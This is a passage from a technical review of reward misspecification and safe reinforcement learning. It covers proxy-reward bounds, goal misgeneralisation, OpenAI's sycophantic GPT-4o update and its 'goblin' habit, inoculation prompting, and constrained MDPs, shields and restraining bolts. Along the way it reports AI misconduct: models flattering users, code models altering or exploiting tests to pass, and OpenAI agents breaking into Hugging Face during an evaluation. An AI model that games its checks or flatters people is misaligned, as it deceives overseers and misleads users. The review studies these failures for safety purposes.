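where ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's direction in this space. Before that point, the path is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. It is therefore within 90° of every reward that could be the true one, and the return under each of them is still rising.

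Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 cases in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens with rewards that people write. They computed the policies from known transition probabilities, so none of the falls came from poor learning.

The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops when the return might fall under even one possible true reward, even if it would still rise under most of them. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ.

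### Staying close to a known policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy whose behaviour is already acceptable, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reward r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. They say an agent hacks the proxy if it optimises the proxy and ends up with a lower true return than the base policy.

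Let x be the new policy's improvement in proxy return over the base policy, and y its improvement in true return. Both are in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. Let D be the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It grows steeply when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. Then

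y ≥ (x − √(1 − r²) · D) / r

If r = 0.8 and D = 1, the true return is certain to improve once x is above 0.6. If r = 0.3 and D is still 1, x has to be above 0.95, which is close to its maximum because x can never exceed D. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, D is infinite and the bound gives no information.

The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) of agents trained in four ways. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants, but its proxy reward also increases when it stands in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

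| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, with a penalty for leaving the base policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone was worse than keeping the base policy in every task, and the penalty reversed this. A fifth test, with a language model, had the same pattern. In the pandemic task, however, the penalised agents achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that was possible with the true reward. The researchers also picked the size of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. (In the tomato task, agents trained on the true reward scored less than the penalised agents, so they can't have learned the best policy for it.)

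The penalty applies to occupancy measures rather than action probabilities, and the difference matters. An insulin controller can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on action probabilities can't, in general, guarantee anything about the true return.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst case directly. Their max-min method considers every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy. For each candidate policy, it finds the reward in this set that gives the lowest return, and it then looks for the policy whose lowest return is highest. The worst case has an exact formula:

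y ≥ r · x − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − x²)

With r = 0.8, D = 1 and x = 0.9, the new formula guarantees an improvement of 0.46, compared with 0.38 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. But both bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, when x is greater than √(1 − r²) · D, so the new formula can't guarantee an improvement for any policy that the old one couldn't.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five tasks with five seeds each. It had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and similar true rewards. The better worst-case returns are to be expected, since the method maximises the worst case. In a more independent test, they scored the trained agents for the traffic and pandemic tasks on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations. The max-min agents had higher average returns and less variation across most of the range. A second version, which assumes that the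 true reward is a weighted sum of known features, did worse when the true reward depended on features it left out.

Both methods need an estimate of how much more often the new policy takes each action than the base policy does. A neural network produces this estimate, and Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained the network too little. As a result, that method's agents still went to places that the base policy never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. There is also no principled way to choose r. The best values in Liu and colleagues' search ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

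### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even if its reward is right in every situation. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find the cheese, but it still runs to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

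They prove that ordinary training can lead to this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one training maze in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. Ignoring the cheese lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.001, so a training process that stops within 0.001 of the best return may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. If 90% of the mazes it meets later have the cheese elsewhere, and its return in each of those is more than 0.8 below the best possible, its average return will be more than 0.72 below the best possible.

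The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but not how likely training is to find it. *Goal misgeneralisation* experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues had already produced examples of such policies in 2022. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on psychologists' models of how conditioned animals generalise from one stimulus to another.

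Editing the mouse's reward wouldn't obviously help, because the reward already favours the cheese in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead change the training mazes, using an adversary that keeps choosing those where the mouse's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on them. In theory, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any later mix of the same mazes.

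In experiments on grid mazes by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes led to goal misgeneralisation. The adversarial methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they didn't always find a policy with minimal regret, and some of their agents still pursued the wrong goal. The approach also requires a simulator that can generate the rare mazes and a reward that is correct in them. The researchers acknowledge that, in practice, the reward may be wrong in such cases.

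## What have reward changes done in large language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the model is the policy. Companies often change the rewards used to train these models, but they rarely publish what happened.

### Where the reward comes from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

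The signals can come from different kinds of source. A preference model predicts which answers people would like. An automatic check runs a program against tests or compares an answer with the known solution. A style grader scores the tone of the writing.

Designers can add such signals together with weights. Xu discusses an example by Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained a model to reason for as many tokens as the prompt requested. Its reward was

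r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |tokens requested − tokens used|

The reward for a correct answer was as large as the penalty for missing the requested length by about 3,300 tokens. The reward change worked as intended, since the model learned to control its output length and gave more correct answers than a model with a hard token limit.

Designers can also use a different reward model for each kind of prompt. These reward models all train the same network, so the share of each kind of prompt in the training data acts rather like a weight on the corresponding reward model.

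### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update contained several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

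Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three new changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. Tan and Hartman's joint tolerance, which was narrower than the range for any single parameter, guards against the same mistake of judging each change separately.

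Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

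Two days after the release, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it blamed the combination of changes but called this an early assessment. That account reports no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without one of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether removing the new reward signal would have been enough to prevent the sycophancy.

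### A slight edit to one reward model

Xu and his collaborators ran a more controlled test of whether the policy jumps in his continuity theorems also happen in practice. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a large open model that handles text and images. The prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each kind of prompt had its own reward model.

| Version | Safety reward model | Training prompts |
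|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original | Full set |
| Model-2 | Slightly modified | Full set |
| Model-3 | Original | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

The other two reward models stayed the same throughout. Human annotators had struggled to label the removed prompts as unsafe or normal, so a reward for being helpful and a reward for avoiding harm may have conflicted on them.

Xu reports that Model-2 differed significantly from Model-1 across a range of safety and human-value benchmarks, all unlike the training data. Model-3 also differed greatly from Model-1, even though both used the same reward models. The behaviour therefore depended on the prompts used in training as well as on how the reward models scored the answers.

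These results support the practical warning that small edits can matter, but they are weaker evidence for the theorems. Xu describes the reward edit as slight but doesn't give its size. Comparing two models also can't distinguish a jump in behaviour from a steep but continuous change. To find a jump, researchers would have to make the edit smaller and smaller and check whether the change in behaviour shrinks with it.

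The difference could also be due to chance. The comparison uses one model per condition, and Xu notes that random sampling during training commonly makes runs differ. He found that two training frameworks gave similar learning curves and final performance, which is some reassurance that the software didn't cause the difference. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference comes from the reward.

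Most of Xu's other evidence comes from other groups' experiments, which he reinterprets in terms of his theory. In one, OpenAI trained its o3-mini models to write code. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. Models trained with a stricter grader that penalised this did not cheat. This is good evidence that changing a reward can change behaviour, but replacing a weak grader with a strict one is not a tiny edit.

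In another experiment, Fu and colleagues rewarded four models for correct reasoning. The models' accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, but the share of answers that obeyed every instruction about things like length or format fell by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Xu explains that the reward didn't depend on following these instructions, so policies that obeyed them were tied with policies that didn't. That would allow obedience to fall, stay the same or rise. The theory doesn't predict which will happen without an account of how the training algorithm chooses between tied policies.

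Xu also discusses a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained a model on human preferences. People's ratings of its performance rose by 9.4 points while its actual performance fell by 1.8. Xu suggests that the model may have jumped to a persuasive but misleading style. But the two figures only compare the model before and after training, so they are just as consistent with gradual drift. Xu is more cautious about a study by Liang and colleagues, in which changing the mixture of training data had large effects. He calls it suggestive because nobody knows how large a reward change the new mixture amounted to.

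### Goblins outside the nerdy personality

In the GPT-4o case, the side effect appeared in the conversations the new reward was meant to improve. A year later, OpenAI reported a habit that had spread to conversations where the reward that caused it didn't apply.

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt specified a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and a separate reward signal encouraged the style during training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this signal also happened to reward metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

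OpenAI first noticed the habit after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. When the words became even more common with GPT-5.4, the company looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

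The company then searched its training records for the cause. It compared answers to the same task with and without the two creature words, and checked which reward signals gave higher scores to the answers that contained them. The Nerdy signal did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared during training. As their rate rose under the Nerdy prompt, it rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. For instance, if the rate under the prompt tripled, the much lower rate without it roughly tripled too.

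A language model uses the same network weights for all its conversations, so a training update made in one context can affect its behaviour in others. A designer would not expect this from the theory of MDPs. A conversation without the Nerdy prompt never turns into one with it, so a reward that applies only under that prompt leaves the value of every action elsewhere unchanged. An agent that solved its task exactly would therefore have no new reason to mention goblins in an ordinary answer.

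The reuse of the model's own answers as training data can make the spread worse. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from these examples and becomes still more likely to use the word.

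After the fourth step, deleting the reward no longer removes the habit, because the model also learns it from the examples. OpenAI therefore retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused as well. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that forbids any mention of these creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) quotes the instruction in full. It suppresses the habit without changing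 what the model has learned, and users can remove it.

This causal account is OpenAI's own, and the evidence for it is mostly observational. The audit shows how often the reward favoured creature words but not by how much. OpenAI acknowledges that the system prompt, which asked for playful language, explains part of the pattern by itself. Creature mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but that removed the prompt as well as the style. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. Still, the audit and the training figures both point to the reward, and no rival explanation fits them equally well.

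### The same reward under different instructions

The Nerdy reward applied under one instruction, but the habit spread to responses given without that instruction. Instructions used during training can also stop an unwanted habit from spreading. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in four settings. To keep a model from learning to write code that merely passes the given tests, they added a request for such code to its training prompts. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. The requests that produced the most unwanted behaviour before training also reduced it most when used during training.

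*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a formal explanation. Let π₀ be the model before this training, C₀ an ordinary prompt, and C_s the same prompt with a request for the unwanted behaviour. For an answer y to a question x, the effect of the request is

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

The more the request raises the probability of an answer, the larger A is. Training on the same answers with the request in place subtracts a multiple of A from the reward signal left for the model to learn from. The request already produces part of the behaviour, so training has less to change.

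For example, suppose a model cheats on 1% of coding tasks under an ordinary prompt and on 50% when the prompt asks it to cheat. Suppose also that training with a faulty grader, which rewards cheating, raises the rate to 80% under whichever prompt is used. Under the ordinary prompt, training raises the odds of cheating from 1:99 to 4:1, a factor of 396. Under the prompt that asks for cheating, it raises them from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of only 4. Training with the same faulty grader therefore strengthens the model's tendency to cheat much less when the prompt already asks for cheating.

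*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which a model should write an expression into one file but can cheat by changing another file that checks the answer. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, were trained with an instruction about this loophole in their prompts, and both exploited it almost 100% of the time during training. In tests without the instruction, the cheating almost disappeared.

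The models were still able to cheat, though. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggest that an inoculated model may learn to show the behaviour only when something in its context triggers it. They tested the method only in supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would work in reinforcement learning.

Later evidence on that question is mixed. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, and the company's risk reports describe its use in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) mentions both but also cites work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking. In other experiments it cites, sentences that resembled the training request could bring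 the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Riché and Warncke attribute part of the benefit to using a fixed prompt during training, whatever its instructions.

Inoculation may help explain why the goblins spread. Tan and colleagues found that only requests with the right meaning protected against a trait spreading. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and didn't mention creatures, so it would have accounted for only part of what the reward favoured. The model could have learned the rest as a general habit. The reused training data could also explain the spread, and OpenAI's published figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

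### What OpenAI now requires before large training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in part by improving its reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

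Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run had to wait while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Smaller runs can reveal a faulty reward with less compute, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in more capable models, such as the car stopping on the slip road in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an organised argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries.

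The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports guidelines that say developers should use both AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training datasets, and should adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their tests. Penalising the visible signs of a fault can hide the fault instead of removing it, so a fall in detected cheating is not enough evidence that a reward change has worked.

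Other guidelines address gaps in the two OpenAI cases. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), researchers should look for the cause of a serious incident with targeted experiments, such as removing one part of the training to see what changes. Neither the GPT-4o account nor the goblin account reports such an experiment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, including as training data or for grading. Such records would make it easier to interrupt a loop like the one that spread the goblins.

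The guidelines also change who can stop a run. As Bu describes them, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. With GPT-4o, testers' doubts were outweighed by good metrics. A formal objection would at least be harder to overlook.

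By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company also said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it keeps frontier models off the live internet and monitors what they do.

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes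 the choice of assessors but objects that they will not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

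## Which other methods give guarantees about behaviour?

In small tasks, a designer can sometimes prove that an agent will behave as required. The usual approach is to state the requirement separately from the reward, then look for a policy with a high return among only those that satisfy the requirement. A safety case for a frontier language model has to rely mostly on tests, because nobody can list everything the model might do.

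### Solving for how often the agent acts

In the constrained MDP with a limit of 0.5 crossings per run, the right penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, gave the drone's two routes the same expected return after the penalty. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can instead find the policy with a linear program, without choosing a weight.

The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a), where each x(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s. Let μ(s′) be the probability that a run starts in s′, C(s, a) the cost of a step, and d the limit on the expected cost. The program is to maximise Σ R(s, a) · x(s, a), subject to

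- Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ C(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ d
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The first condition requires visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, which excludes frequencies that no policy could produce. The solution gives the policy directly, because the probability of each action in a state is that action's share of the state's total frequency.

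The drone has one real choice, so only two frequencies matter: x for the short route and y for the detour, with x + y at most 1. Maximising 7x + 5y subject to x + 0.1y ≤ 0.5 gives x ≈ 0.44 and y ≈ 0.56, for an average return of 5.89. Adjusting the penalty weight could not single out this mixture. With a single cost limit, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, even on a much larger map.

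If the transition probabilities are correct, the policy is guaranteed to meet the limit and has the highest return of any policy that does. But the limit applies to an average. A drone that always flies the detour crosses the playground on one flight in ten, and in about 26% of ten-flight weeks it will cross at least twice.

If the designer has to estimate the transition probabilities, she can guarantee less. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 test flights on the detour and crosses the playground on 100 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.139. Errors also build up over long runs. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and every estimated set of transition probabilities is within η of the true one (half the sum of the absolute differences), a policy's expected cost can be wrong by up to

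γη / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, an error of η = 0.001 allows the cost to be wrong by up to 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. The designer can lower d by this amount to be safe, but the agent then earns a lower return. She also has to collect the data, and the agent may break the limit while it explores. Deep constrained algorithms, which adjust a penalty weight during training, don't solve the linear program, so the designer has to test whether the trained policy meets the limit.

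### Writing an obligation and checking it

A discounted cost gives little weight to late violations. At γ = 0.9, a crossing on the fiftieth step counts for about 0.6% as much as one on the first. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead limit the undiscounted probability that their windy drone ever reaches the playground. They write the requirement in a deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions:

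⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇playground)]

From the inside outwards, ◇playground means the drone reaches the playground at some point, and ¬ negates this. P≥0.75 means the negated statement holds with probability at least 0.75. s-stit, short for "strategically sees to it that", means the agent α has a policy that ensures what follows, and ⊗ makes this an obligation.

In this logic, an agent ought to ensure whatever all its optimal policies ensure, so its obligations follow from its reward. A drone with no playground penalty is not obliged to avoid the playground, even if the hospital wants it to. The check is useful because it exposes this mismatch. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 version of the logic, an obligation depended only on the best action at the current moment. The first step of the detour would then ensure very little, because the drone could still turn back. The 2024 version assumes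 that the agent keeps following its optimal policy.

The check has three steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the reward.
2. Delete every action that this policy doesn't take, so that only chance decides what happens next.
3. Use Storm, a program for analysing such models, to compute the probability of the required behaviour and compare it with the threshold.

In the three-route example, with a penalty of 2, the drone takes the short route, which never avoids the playground, so the check fails. With a penalty of 3, the drone avoids the playground on 90% of runs, which passes a threshold of 0.75 but not 0.95. If several policies are optimal, the algorithm picks one with a fixed tie-breaking rule and checks only that one, so at a switching point the result could depend on the rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a modified version could require every optimal policy to pass.

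They also ran the check on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over three million transitions. On a laptop processor, the reported checks of obligations took 21 to 25 seconds, while checking whether any policy could ensure the same behaviour took 47 to 63 seconds. The obligation checks were probably faster because they fix the policy first, which leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions to analyse.

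### Adjusting the policy without touching the reward

If the optimal policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjust the policy directly instead of editing the reward and solving the task again. Their drone can choose among four moves in each of 16 states, so its policy has 64 action probabilities. For each one, they can calculate how a small change would affect the expected return and the probability of avoiding the playground. These two sets of slopes, or gradients, show how to change the policy to improve either quantity.

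They first tried blending two policies, the most compliant one and the one with the highest return, in 100 steps. The return fell at first and began to recover only after about 40 steps. By about step 50, the blend no longer met the threshold of 0.75, so the best acceptable blend was the most compliant policy they had started from. Two gradient methods gave these results:

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected return |
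|---|---|---|
| Highest return | Near 0 | 142 |
| Average of the two gradients | Almost 1 | Just below 110 |
| Alternating gradients | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

(The returns are above 10 because the drone keeps earning points while it stays at the hospital.)

With averaged gradients, the drone became far more cautious than required and lost about 23% of its return. The alternating method follows the avoidance gradient while the probability is below 0.75 and the return gradient once it is above. This reduced the loss to about 16%, but the probability then oscillates around the threshold, so the designer still has to check the policy she keeps. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best compliant policy. The experiment doesn't include that policy for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable.

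A more complicated obligation allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it also visited a checkpoint where staff inspect the cargo. The policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected return below 40 because, without memory, it couldn't switch to the faster route after the inspection. Avoiding the playground was therefore the better way to comply.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts from a policy that meets the requirement and changes it one state at a time. In each state, it considers only actions that pass a test of the probability of satisfying the requirement, and it switches to one if this raises the return. It stops when no such switch raises the return. They prove that the final policy meets the requirement and is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. Their argument is that every policy along the way meets the requirement,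 every switch raises the return, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

However, the test as printed is too weak to support the first part of that argument. It compares the threshold with the probability of success from the current state, but the requirement applies to the whole run. Suppose a drone must reach the hospital with probability at least 0.5, and half of all flights fail on the first step. The surviving drones always arrive if they fly slowly, but only half arrive if they fly fast. Flying fast passes the test because the chance of success from that state is 0.5, yet it lowers the overall chance from 0.5 to 0.25. Checking the whole policy from the initial state before accepting each change would prevent this.

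Makarova and Abbas tried the algorithm on two tasks, with four and six states, where they could find the best policy by listing every one. In the smaller task, the algorithm found the best policy for both requirements they tested. In the larger one, it stopped at a worse policy for both. Allowing some random changes helped, but for one of the two requirements it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 trials. The algorithm also considers only deterministic policies. For the three-route drone with a limit of 0.5 crossings, the best policy it could find is the detour, which has a return of 5, compared with 5.89 for the mixture.

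### Blocking actions as they happen

A shield is a program that checks each action the agent is about to take and rejects or replaces any that would break the requirement. In the three-route example, suppose a shield allows an action only if the drone can still keep its chance of a crossing at or below 0.1. The shield blocks the first step of the short route and allows the other two options, so the drone flies the detour even with no playground penalty in its reward. When a colleague doubled the penalty for each step, a drone with a playground penalty of 3 went back over the playground. A shielded drone couldn't do that, but it would gain nothing by flying the detour, because its return would be 0.

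A shield that checks each flight separately can be stricter than a limit on averages. If stronger wind blows the drone over the playground on half of its detours, a shield whose model includes this keeps the drone at base. A constrained MDP with the same limit of 0.1 would still let the drone fly the detour on 20% of runs.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) compares several methods related to shielding. The Simplex architecture switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts danger. Predictive safety filters use a model to change an unsafe action into one that keeps the system within its limits. Recovery methods use a learned estimate of the risk to decide when to switch to a backup policy, so they are only as reliable as that estimate.

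A shield protects the environment while it is running, but the policy behind it may be unsafe. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random 12-by-12 grids containing coins worth 5 points each. The agent knew how its moves worked but had to discover the rewards, and it was required to avoid all the coins with probability above 0.75. A shield stopped it from breaking this rule as it explored. When the policy was updated using only the estimated gradient of the return, its probability of avoiding the coins without the shield fell below 0.2 on average. The agent never took a forbidden action, so training did not change the policy's preference for such actions.

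The researchers then trained the policy with the alternating gradients while the shield was in place, so that the policy itself learned to avoid coins. They suggest that a designer could then remove the shield to save computation. But the average probability of avoiding coins levelled off below the threshold, so at least some of these agents would still have needed the shield.

### Punishing violations with a restraining bolt

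In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced restraining bolts, which work through the reward. The designer writes rules in temporal logic, and a small automaton for each rule tracks the relevant events, as a reward machine does. The agent receives extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that this can fail for any size of reward. Its example is a merchant that gets 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for delivering each item to market. A norm forbids cutting wood. The merchant receives a bonus r for complying on every step when it isn't cutting wood, so it gets r on nearly every step, whatever else it does.

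With γ = 0.9, no value of r makes the merchant both obey the norm and go to market. It obeys the norm only if r is above 103.1, but once r is above 60.0 it does better to stay in a bandit area and make hopeless attempts to escape, because this prolongs the run and earns more bonuses.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. In the same example, any penalty above 103.1 for cutting wood makes the merchant collect only ore and take it to market, because waiting no longer earns it anything. The automaton resets after each violation. Otherwise, the punishment would continue after the first violation whatever the merchant did, and the merchant would have no reason to avoid a second.

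These normative restraining bolts can also represent contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once the agent has broken another rule. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a bandit area and 120 if it met an attack there without giving up its goods. It had to pass through the first bandit area, where it surrendered its goods, and it avoided the second. The researchers found these penalties by trial and error, so there was no guarantee that they would work elsewhere.

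*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, was meant to supply the missing guarantee. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm as a separate objective. If every state has an action that is best for all the norms, some policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm. When norms conflict, the designer ranks them, and an algorithm that builds on Rodríguez Soto's method for computing ethical weights finds the penalties. The agent also learns separate action values for each norm, so the designer can switch a norm off without retraining the agent.

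AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, describes a merchant who must reach the market by a deadline and, as a lower priority, avoid bandit areas. The merchant enters one because it would otherwise miss the deadline, then takes a less profitable path to avoid another. According to the summary, the guarantee depends on the agent learning optimal behaviour.

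Minimising violations can conflict with doing the task, as it did when a large ethical weight kept the drone at base. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) acknowledge in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that where every useful action carries some risk of breaking the top norm, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore its task and all the other norms. They therefore allow a large improvement on a lower norm to outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. They also replace the algorithm for computing penalties, which can't handle large tasks, with a search that trains agents on sampled penalties and compares the results. This makes the method usable with neural networks in the game Pac-Man, but the designer again has to choose penalties by testing them.

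### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler controller

The policy wrapper that Malaniya and colleagues propose is for tasks where the system must reach a goal and stay there. It combines a trained policy with a fallback controller that provably does this from any starting state, though perhaps inefficiently. At each step, the wrapper uses the trained policy only if one of two things happens:

- The policy's own value estimate exceeds the best value recorded so far by at least a fixed amount ν.
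- A random draw allows it, with a probability that shrinks over time.

Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combination. The proof depends on the trained policy acting only finitely many times. Its value estimate has an upper limit, so the estimate can rise by ν only finitely many times. If the random draws select the trained policy with probability 0.99ᵗ at step t, they do so only 100 times on average over an infinite run. After the trained policy's last action, the fallback runs alone and reaches the goal from whatever state the trained policy left the system in.

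The guarantee holds even if the trained policy's reward is wrong or its value estimates are inaccurate, but it covers only reaching the destination. Malaniya and colleagues write that their wrapper doesn't prevent constraint violations, so a wrapped drone guaranteed to reach the hospital could still fly over the playground on the way.

### What each method needs and costs

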